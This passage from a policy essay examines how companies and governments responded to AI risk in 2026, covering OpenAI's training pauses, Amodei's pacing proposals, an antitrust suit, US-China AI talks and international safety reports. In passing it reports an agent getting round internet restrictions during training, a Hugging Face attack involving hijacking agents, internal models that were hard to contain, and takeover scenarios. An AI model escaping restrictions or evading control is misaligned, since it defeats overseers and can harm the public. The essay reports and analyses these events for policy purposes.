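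A second, broader pause ran from 20 September to 1 October and covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (IANS, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused because an agent got round its internet restrictions during training and used a public chatbot. OpenAI then decided to stop giving frontier models internet access during training, according to *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026).

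These pauses show that a leading company will sometimes stop without a treaty, a law or a promise from its rivals. They are weaker evidence that a shared forecast causes restraint. OpenAI was responding to failures and test results in its own systems, and another escape could have harmed its customers, its reputation and its legal position. A company that thought extinction was impossible might have done the same. The pauses were also too short to set OpenAI back much in the race.

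### Four chief rivals agree

By early September many people besides Amodei were asking for restraint. The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the laboratories in a letter to coordinate the pace of development (New York State Assembly, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that laboratories might need to slow down as AI automated more research and became harder to monitor (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). An Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the industry's leaders of "gambling with our lives" (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*).

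On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. He thought the Hugging Face attack could have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

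Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. This step would let others check whether the company kept its promises, but would not oblige it to slow development.

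Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis had all endorsed the essay by that evening. Musk had signed the pause letter in 2023 but had stayed out of the industry's more recent calls for a slowdown. Each of the four could now see that the other three publicly favoured a slower pace, which brought their views much closer to common knowledge than private worry would have. But none of them had specified how slow the pace should be. Hassabis wrote that the details needed working through, and Berkowitz points out that the companies had yet to agree on what "slow" meant.

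China was another obstacle. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by as much as their companies led Chinese ones, because otherwise Chinese projects that had not slowed down would overtake them. He also hoped that slowing down would give safety researchers an extra year or two. If their lead is shorter than that, companies in democratic countries cannot gain all of that time without China's cooperation, even if they agree with one another.

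Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for new legislation or an exemption from competition law. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. In October, OpenAI was still promising to publish concrete proposals for pacing "soon". By early December, the companies had held talks but had not announced a common limit on speed.

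### The lawsuit

Talks between competitors about slowing down can be illegal. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main American law against agreements that restrict competition. They accuse the companies of agreeing to improve their products more slowly (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They want a court order against the alleged agreement and damages worth three times their losses.

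The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' responses as acceptance. Amodei wrote that some safety conversations would need a narrow legal waiver, which the plaintiffs cite as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. They also cite Altman's refusal to wait for a waiver as evidence of intent. They do not allege that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

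Experiments on common knowledge suggest that rivals coordinate better when they state their expectations openly, but open statements can also give plaintiffs a case. Private talks would leave less evidence but would do less to reassure rivals who weren't included. The suit is only an accusation, and Altman's remarks suggest that legal risk had not stopped the companies from talking. It may still have discouraged them from agreeing on anything as definite as a speed limit.

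Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and think that safety talks can take place without one. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Mengesha suggests a form of coordination that requires less agreement. Each company would file plans with a public authority for responding to particular events, such as a model copying itself to outside computers. Companies that disagreed about how likely such an event was could still learn how the others would respond. Mengesha expects companies to resist, because published plans would limit their freedom to decide later and reveal the trade-offs they would accept.

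### The same verdict for different reasons

Anthropic claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. In October METR, an evaluation group, reviewed that claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

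Different reasons for the same risk estimate would matter as soon as the models improved. Suppose two companies or governments both put the risk at 1 per cent, one because it trusts the safeguards and the other because it thinks the model is too weak to do much damage. If the next model is far stronger and has the same safeguards, the first may still say 1 per cent while the second says 10. Having agreed only on the original number, they would then disagree about whether to stop, perhaps when a joint decision was most urgent.

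METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had shown METR some examples withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Rivals who had read only the public report might therefore have agreed with Anthropic for poor reasons.

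### Disagreement inside the companies

In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

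These colleagues share much more evidence than rival governments would, and they still disagree about what to do. It is unclear how common each view is, but at Anthropic, at least, some senior staff are worried too. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, the company's alignment lead, Evan Hubinger, agreed with his warning and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 per cent. Hubinger's estimate did not commit the company to stopping.

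Some employees were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Such a policy would keep dangerous abilities away from the public, but it might do little to slow a race, because a company could still use its hidden models to build better ones. In the pacing model by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden progress also makes restraint harder to sustain. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could delay releases.

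### Amodei's second proposal

On 30 November Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside each company. He also wanted a "speed limit" on using AI to improve AI, and government powers to pace development. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, a step the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also encouraged. Amodei still considered a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. But he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

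This time Anthropic accepted some delay without waiting for its rivals. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and would postpone the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wanted the law to make everyone wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic was willing to wait alone for between a sixth and a quarter of the time it thought appropriate for all. The gap roughly indicates how much competition limited its restraint, though the company may also have wanted to try a short delay first.

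### Does the alarm serve the leaders?

Many critics think the leading companies would profit from a slowdown they helped to design. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. Karpf argues that the industry should not be trusted to police itself, even if Amodei's fears are genuine. Trent compares pacing to a moat that protects the leading companies. Amodei gave this argument some support in September, when he wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

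David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI chief, dared OpenAI and Anthropic in September to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that failing to do so would show they were seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Anthropic's 14-day wait and training delay partly met this challenge. Sacks still called the November plan regulatory capture, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

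The plan's details are the best evidence against this charge. In passages quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he would not let companies escape lawsuits merely by complying with them. A company seeking protection would be more likely to ask for one weak national standard and immunity from claims. A delay before companies can use a much stronger model to help build its successor would also restrict the companies with the strongest models most. But large companies can afford audits and risk assessments more easily than small ones.

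Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh, but this doesn't settle the matter. Shareholders may have expected regulation to protect the company, or they may have thought a six-week delay would cost the company little. Both explanations are compatible with a real danger, since a company can profit from a true warning.

Mowshowitz criticises Anthropic from the opposite direction, arguing that it is racing to superintelligence while setting an example of safety, and so encourages rivals to copy both. He supports many of Amodei's legislative proposals but considers Anthropic's best practices badly inadequate for what it is trying to build. Critics who share his forecast fault the companies for changing so little in response to their own shared alarm.

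### Why the effect of beliefs is hard to isolate

To measure the effect of a shared forecast, a researcher would give it to some companies and withhold it from others. But in 2026 every leading American company saw much the same events at about the same time. The Hugging Face attack made people more afraid of AI, but it also exposed OpenAI to blame and gave politicians a reason to intervene. Any of these changes could have made OpenAI more cautious.

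Political pressure was growing too. Amodei published his September essay 52 days before the midterm elections, while members of Congress were demanding action and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a ban on the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others. When the November essay appeared, Democrats were due to take control of both houses of Congress in January, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expected AI legislation to become more likely. By then, even a company that did not believe its own warnings would have had reason to propose rules.

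Outsiders cannot reliably tell what executives believe from their public statements. Altman told an interviewer in September that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. He may have meant it, but companies also delay going public for financial reasons. Outsiders also cannot tell whether a company would have finished a model a month earlier if its rivals had been less worried.

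## What governments have done while disagreeing

On 14 September 2026, two days after Dario Amodei called for slower AI development, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press report *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. Three months earlier, his administration had forced Amodei's company to withdraw two AI models. People within a government have different expectations, and its policies can rest on several forecasts at once.

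### Several forecasts in Washington

Trump's tone changed during the autumn. In October he announced a task force on AI led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* that he said in early November "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. According to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*, he told foreign leaders on 19 November that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

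These remarks conflict less than they seem to. Trump's September comment was about extinction, while guardrails could be meant to guard against cyberattacks or faulty products. He may now take some dangers more seriously without having changed his mind about loss of control. The November elections also gave him a reason to sound more careful.

The Commerce Department's actions in June fit a more worried view of AI. On 12 June it used export controls, which limit what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Yet an executive order issued that month called only for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and it said it created no licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many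 Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is, in practice, a licensing system.

Export controls address what foreigners might do with a model, so the officials who used them did not necessarily fear that the models would escape control. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore could not tell how dangerous a model had to be before the government would step in.

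On 29 September Trump and a group of AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, a law firm, November 2026) explains that the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, so the title does not mean that the signatories expect machines that far exceed humans. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters) reported that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose auditors before they know what standards the auditors will apply. The accord did not require its signatories to agree on a forecast, because someone who fears extinction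 and someone who fears a data leak can both support an audit.

In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*.

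Each of these policies makes sense under a different forecast.

| Who acted | What they did | A forecast that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, in September | Called extinction fears a hoax | Humans will stay in control of AI |
| Commerce Department | Forced the withdrawal of two models | Some models are already dangerous in foreign hands |
| White House | Negotiated voluntary audits | Companies can manage the dangers if someone checks |
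| Sanders and Casar | Proposed a ban | Nobody can safely build superintelligence |

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks with China, has given reasons for both caution and speed. In November he said that keeping American laboratories ahead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also played down his differences with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip exports. In September he had called for more American open-source models to compete with China's. Such models could win users abroad but would make dangerous abilities harder to contain.

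A Chinese official could find support in this record for almost any theory of American intentions. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, proof that a country is reluctant to enter a race can prevent one, but the United States can hardly offer such proof when its departments act on different forecasts and control of Congress is about to change. Internal disagreement has not stopped the American government from acting, but it has favoured steps that officials can take alone or that companies can accept voluntarily.

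### What Chinese officials say about control

President Xi Jinping has spoken about control of AI more consistently than Trump. At the White House on 24 September, he said that China and the US should ensure that AI development is "always under human control" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) contrasted this with Trump's resistance to curbs. Xi repeated the point in Shenzhen on 19 November and called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

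These remarks include no estimate of how likely humans are to lose control, or when. Chinese technical bodies have been more specific. In 2024 China's national cybersecurity standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* that lists, among future risks, an AI that gathers resources, copies itself and tries to take control from humans. This is close to what Western researchers mean by loss of control. Some Chinese scientists have gone further, including Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In Beijing in March 2024, he and Western researchers called for a rule that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval.

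An American official might still discount Xi's warnings. "Human control" can mean preventing a machine from seizing power, keeping people in charge of weapons, or keeping a government in charge of its companies. China would also gain from an American slowdown, and Xi's public remarks did not commit China to slowing down itself.

China's foreign ministry has been hostile to some foreign warnings about AI. *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (ABC News, 2026) reports that two days after Amodei's essay, the ministry said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Amodei had written that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China, but also that the United States should slow China's progress and keep restricting its chip purchases. A Chinese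 reader could accept that AI is dangerous and still see the essay as a plan to keep China behind. Khrushchev had similar grounds to distrust Kennedy's warnings about China's bomb.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* reports that a company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website or app. The draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*.

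The ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse. Exempting public technology fits that aim, since controls on it would come too late. But easier licensing for open-source exports suggests that officials also want foreigners to adopt Chinese models. If they mainly feared loss of control over AI, they would have reason to treat the release of a powerful open model as the most dangerous export.

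### Is China running the race that Americans describe?

American officials often justify speed by pointing to a race with China. "Whoever wins with AI wins," Trump told reporters in September. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that this race narrative is misleading, because there is little evidence that China's government is racing to use superintelligence to dominate the world. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* is also sceptical of the narrative. Transformer's history of it traces much of it to Silicon Valley and the Washington officials Silicon Valley persuaded.

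China's published plans support this view to some extent. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 promotes the use of AI throughout the economy and aims for more than 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and similar applications by 2027. ABC News describes American companies as pursuing the most advanced AI with the best chips, and China as seeking worldwide adoption of cheaper, open models. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could legally buy, because it was trying to build its own industry. A government that thought the next two years would decide everything would probably buy the best chips it could get. China's choice is more consistent with expecting a longer contest and worrying more about dependence on an American supplier.

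The opposing view is that the race is real and China has good reason not to advertise it. China's 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, spoke in 2025 of developing superintelligence. The United States has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems, while China has accused the United States of trying to build a monopoly. China's government could also have a secret programme alongside its public plans about factories and hospitals.

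Public evidence shows that the Chinese government competes hard in AI and that some Chinese companies want to build AGI, but it does not show the government leading a race to superintelligence. That could change, because American restrictions meant to win such a race give China a stronger reason to join it. Chinese leaders may also come to believe that AI is winner-take-all if they hear American officials describe it that way, even if they began with a different forecast.

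### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the two countries agreed to start new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials thought the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The chance to gain that insight is a good reason for the United States to attend, but it also gives China good reason to share little.

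Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed trade and AI in New York on 20 September, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry said afterwards that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of that month's trade consultations, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Trade officials were therefore handling AI alongside tariffs, which gave AI regular meetings and senior attention but also meant that trade disputes could disrupt the AI talks.

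Xi's visit to Washington later that week produced two promises about AI. Both governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), announce a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by or in November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The White House said that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement called it AI. That mismatch did little harm, but it would be more serious if the governments disagreed about what counted as an incident.

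On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the dialogue to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping humans in command of the technology, The Straits Times reports in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He hoped to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", but warned that the countries' interests would not always coincide. A week later, public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

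Those details will affect whether anyone uses the channel. Suppose an American company lost control of an AI agent that could break into well-protected systems. A warning might help China defend itself, but it would also reveal the failure and the agent's capabilities. Unlike warnings sent through the confidential channel in Ding's model, those sent through the US–China channel go directly to the rival. A government would therefore have most reason to use it when the other country would probably discover the incident anyway or might mistake it for a deliberate attack. For example, an escaped agent attacking Chinese networks from American servers could look like an act of war.

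Relations were tense before the next summit. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The same day, EconoTimes reported in *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026) that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson had called for international cooperation on AI governance.

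Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for about an hour on 19 November, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). Xi asked for coordination on AI's risks, and Trump proposed cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Trump told NBC afterwards that both leaders favoured at least minimal guardrails but had not discussed what "minimal" meant, as BigGo Finance reports in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). At the regional leaders' meeting in the city that day, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

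Bessent reported the most specific result the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The first commitment is broader, since it would cover a drone choosing its own target, which few people would call a major military action. It would go well beyond the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, while the second might leave most autonomous weapons unrestricted.

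Xiong's account of the meeting mentions Xi's general call for human control but no military agreement. The leaders may well have reached one, but because only one side has described it, it is a poor basis for common knowledge. A joint text would show each government and its armed forces exactly what the other had accepted.

It is unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting was the exchange promised for November. The leaders discussed AI, and Bessent had said beforehand that the meeting would advance the dialogue. But neither Xiong's account nor Bessent's later remarks, as reported by AsiaOne, mention a separate session for officials or experts, an exchange of testing methods or a working incident channel. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

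### Why the two governments agreed on so little

Before the Washington summit, the China scholar Samm Sacks told the Associated Press that a formal agreement might be nearly impossible. She thought it would be enough for the leaders to create "political space" by acknowledging that AI endangered both countries. By late November they had more or less done this by publicly supporting some protection against AI's dangers, and each had heard the other do so. But neither had offered to slow development, which suggests that a vague shared concern isn't enough to produce restraint.

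Different estimates of the danger are part of the explanation. Trump considers extinction a hoax, so he has no reason to give up a lead to prevent it. But he also thinks that the winner in AI wins everything, and in the RAND model of an AI race, either belief can be enough to make a country accelerate. His refusal to slow down therefore does not show how he would act if he changed his mind about the danger.

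China's position is equally hard to interpret. In Roussel and colleagues' model, the laggard is sometimes the one that races, but China, the laggard here, has publicly asked for coordination while the United States has resisted it. Chinese leaders may fear the technology more than Americans do, or they may not expect the contest to end with a single winner. They may also be asking for restraint because they expect the United States to refuse, in which case China would not have to hold back either.

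Washington and Beijing plainly distrust each other, but distrust probably was not the main obstacle to a joint slowdown in 2026, because neither government had publicly proposed a deal that would limit its own progress. Governments that wanted to slow down together but feared cheating would probably argue about inspections, limits on computing power and penalties. The published results of these talks include none of these.

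Rival interests explain the pattern better. The measures the two countries did discuss would put neither at much of a disadvantage in the AI race. Officials can exchange warnings and testing methods while companies keep developing AI at full speed, and a general can approve an attack that AI helped to plan. Bessent defended the military agreement by saying it had "nothing to do with competition". In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, Sarah Kreps said that both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but that their belief in AI's competitive value made aggressive joint action very difficult.

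This conclusion is based on what the governments have said in public, and private talks may have gone further. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, said in September that there was "a growing need" for cooperation on AI. Modest agreements could also make larger ones easier. For example, if officials exchange testing methods, they may learn whether they mean the same thing by a dangerous model, which they would need to know before agreeing to restrain one.

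### Countries that depend on other people's forecasts

Most governments cannot decide how fast the leading companies develop AI, but their citizens would also be harmed if humans lost control of it. On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI's risks. The ambassadors could not inspect those companies' strongest internal models, and because the companies build the technology, they had reason to wonder whether commercial interests had influenced the briefing.

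One remedy is to test models independently. In 2023 Britain set up what is now its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models from the leading companies, usually by voluntary agreement. This means one middle power does not have to rely entirely on company announcements for evidence. But a company can withdraw voluntary access, and tests of a finished model reveal little about a more powerful one still in training. Several countries could share the cost of testing, ideally with separate teams using different methods.

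Middle powers may need less precise forecasts than the superpowers. A country that cannot win the AI race has no prospect of victory to weigh against the danger, so even a fairly small chance of catastrophe gives it a reason to prefer that others slow down. But a government that relies on American protection might expect to benefit from an American victory, or fear a Chinese one more than it fears a race. Japan and Brazil could therefore accept the same estimate of danger and want different policies from Washington.

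Some middle powers also control things the leaders need. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and South Korean companies make much of the fast memory that AI chips use. Supplier countries could in principle make further sales depend on safety tests or inspections. But the Netherlands has restricted exports to China partly under American pressure, so it has used its leverage to act on an American forecast at least as much as on its own. A supplier that tried to restrain the United States would risk retaliation from an ally it depends on, and would be much more likely to succeed if other suppliers acted with it.

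The European Union can set conditions for selling AI in its large market. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of those risks. Companies that want European customers have to produce evidence that other governments could use. But rules about sales have less effect on a model that a company keeps for its own research.

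The superpowers offer smaller countries different roles. China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for AI governance, its foreign ministry said in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Trump opposes global regulation. The UN would give middle powers a voice, though it could not compel either superpower to slow down. Other countries could make a more limited request and ask Washington and Beijing to pass on serious alerts from their incident channel. As announced, the channel connects only the two governments, but an escaped AI agent could just as easily reach a hospital in Nairobi.

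## Attempts to write a common forecast

Two international groups of scientists now publish regular assessments of AI for governments to share. Independent forecasters have written more detailed and more alarming accounts, and critics have replied with calmer ones. None of these is yet a shared forecast, because no group of rival governments or companies has publicly accepted any of them. But they give some idea of what people with opposed views can agree on and what that agreement has changed.

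### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who has warned that AI could threaten human existence. The second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), appeared in February 2026. Bengio and a team of over 30 writers, whom governments do not choose, decide what to print. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, nominate people to a panel that comments on drafts. The report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of Bengio or the governments that supported it.

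These rules protect the writers from political pressure, but they also let a government nominate an adviser without accepting any of the findings. The United States is not on the 2026 list of nominating countries. It backed the first edition, in January 2025, and its officials commented on drafts of the second, but they declined to support the final text for reasons that remain unclear. A Chinese official who accepts the report therefore can't assume that the US government accepts it too.

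On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues write that some experts consider human extinction plausible. Others consider it implausible because they think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it. They don't estimate how likely loss of control is, or how many experts hold each view.

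They do report probabilities for the narrower question of whether AI could soon make as much progress in two years as it made between 2018 and 2024. In a pilot study, the median AI forecasting expert put the chance at 20 per cent and the median superforecaster at 8 per cent. For the state of AI in 2030, the report uses four scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 |
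|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Does some tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of help |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that can do many professional tasks that take people a month |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at mental work |

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and don't say which is most likely. Two governments could endorse the whole report while one prepared for a plateau in AI progress and the other for AI that outperforms its scientists.

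The report also dates quickly. It covers evidence published before December 2025 and says that AI agents could complete software tasks that take people half an hour, with an 80 per cent success rate. If the trend at the time continued, they would complete projects that take people hours by 2027 or 2028. METR's result for an early version of Mythos passed that mark within months. The report's leaders, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, had already explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why they had begun to publish shorter updates between editions.

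### One design, two panels

While the first edition was still in preparation, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024) that no single body could do everything such a report requires. A body that includes every government will be slow, and its members may weaken the findings. A group of independent scientists can work faster, but governments may not feel bound by its findings. Much of the newest evidence also belongs to companies that have commercial reasons to keep it secret.

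Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. Scientists would write one every year on the risks of the most advanced AI. The United Nations would write the other with governments over several years, on the model of the climate panel, and it would cover benefits as well as risks. They warned that a UN report written by scientists alone might weaken the message about risk and still fail to win governments' commitment.

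Two reports now exist, but the UN chose roughly the arrangement that Pouget and colleagues had advised against. The General Assembly created its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The 40 members come from universities, companies, governments and elsewhere and serve until February 2029, according to Minkara of the UN's Washington office. They act as individuals, not as representatives of their countries. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with China and Russia in favour and the United States and Paraguay against. The panel nevertheless includes two members from the United States and two from China.

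The panel published its first findings in July in the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). The panel's mandate is to document both scientific consensus and disagreement. The members describe the text as a "broad consensus" in which nobody has to endorse every point. They warn that the gap between AI's abilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems are lacking. The executive summary doesn't include an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. A full report is due in 2027.

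The lack of probabilities likely made agreement easier. Pouget and colleagues wrote that political interests could distort an assessment's judgments of how likely future scenarios are, and noted that critics accuse the climate panel of being too optimistic for the sake of compromise. Tone alone can cause disagreement, as when Ireland's representative recorded a dissent from the 2024 interim version of the safety report because its general tone was "excessively negative".

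Agreement between the two reports is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups would be. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and at least two more scientists, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, advised on the first and sit on the UN panel. Shared members help to avoid duplication, which is why Pouget and colleagues recommended them, but they also make it more likely that both reports will make the same mistakes.

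### What governments have taken from the reports

When the panel's report came out, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). Governments seem to have borrowed from the safety report, though mostly its way of classifying risks. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, summarise a private discussion among AI policy specialists that July. Some participants linked the safety report to the incident-reporting rules in SB 53, California's law on advanced AI. Others said the report's three categories of risk (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) appear in Chinese AI law.

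If both accounts are right, officials in rival countries are starting to use the same names for the same dangers, which could make it easier to define an incident or compare tests. But officials who use the same word for a danger can still disagree a hundredfold about how likely it is. In the remarks that Tanner and colleagues summarise, no participant links either report to a decision to slow AI development.

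The UN panel presented its findings in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, at the first meeting on AI governance to include all 193 member states. The co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence. In consultations before the meeting, governments ranked building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many governments may fear being left out of AI more than losing control of it, and a better estimate of the danger might not change that.

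### Two opposite forecasts

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about a race to superintelligence. An American company automates its own research, China steals one of its models, and both governments fear falling behind. In one ending, the race continues and AI kills everyone. In the other, the Americans slow down long enough to build an AI they can control, which leaves a small group of people with enormous power.

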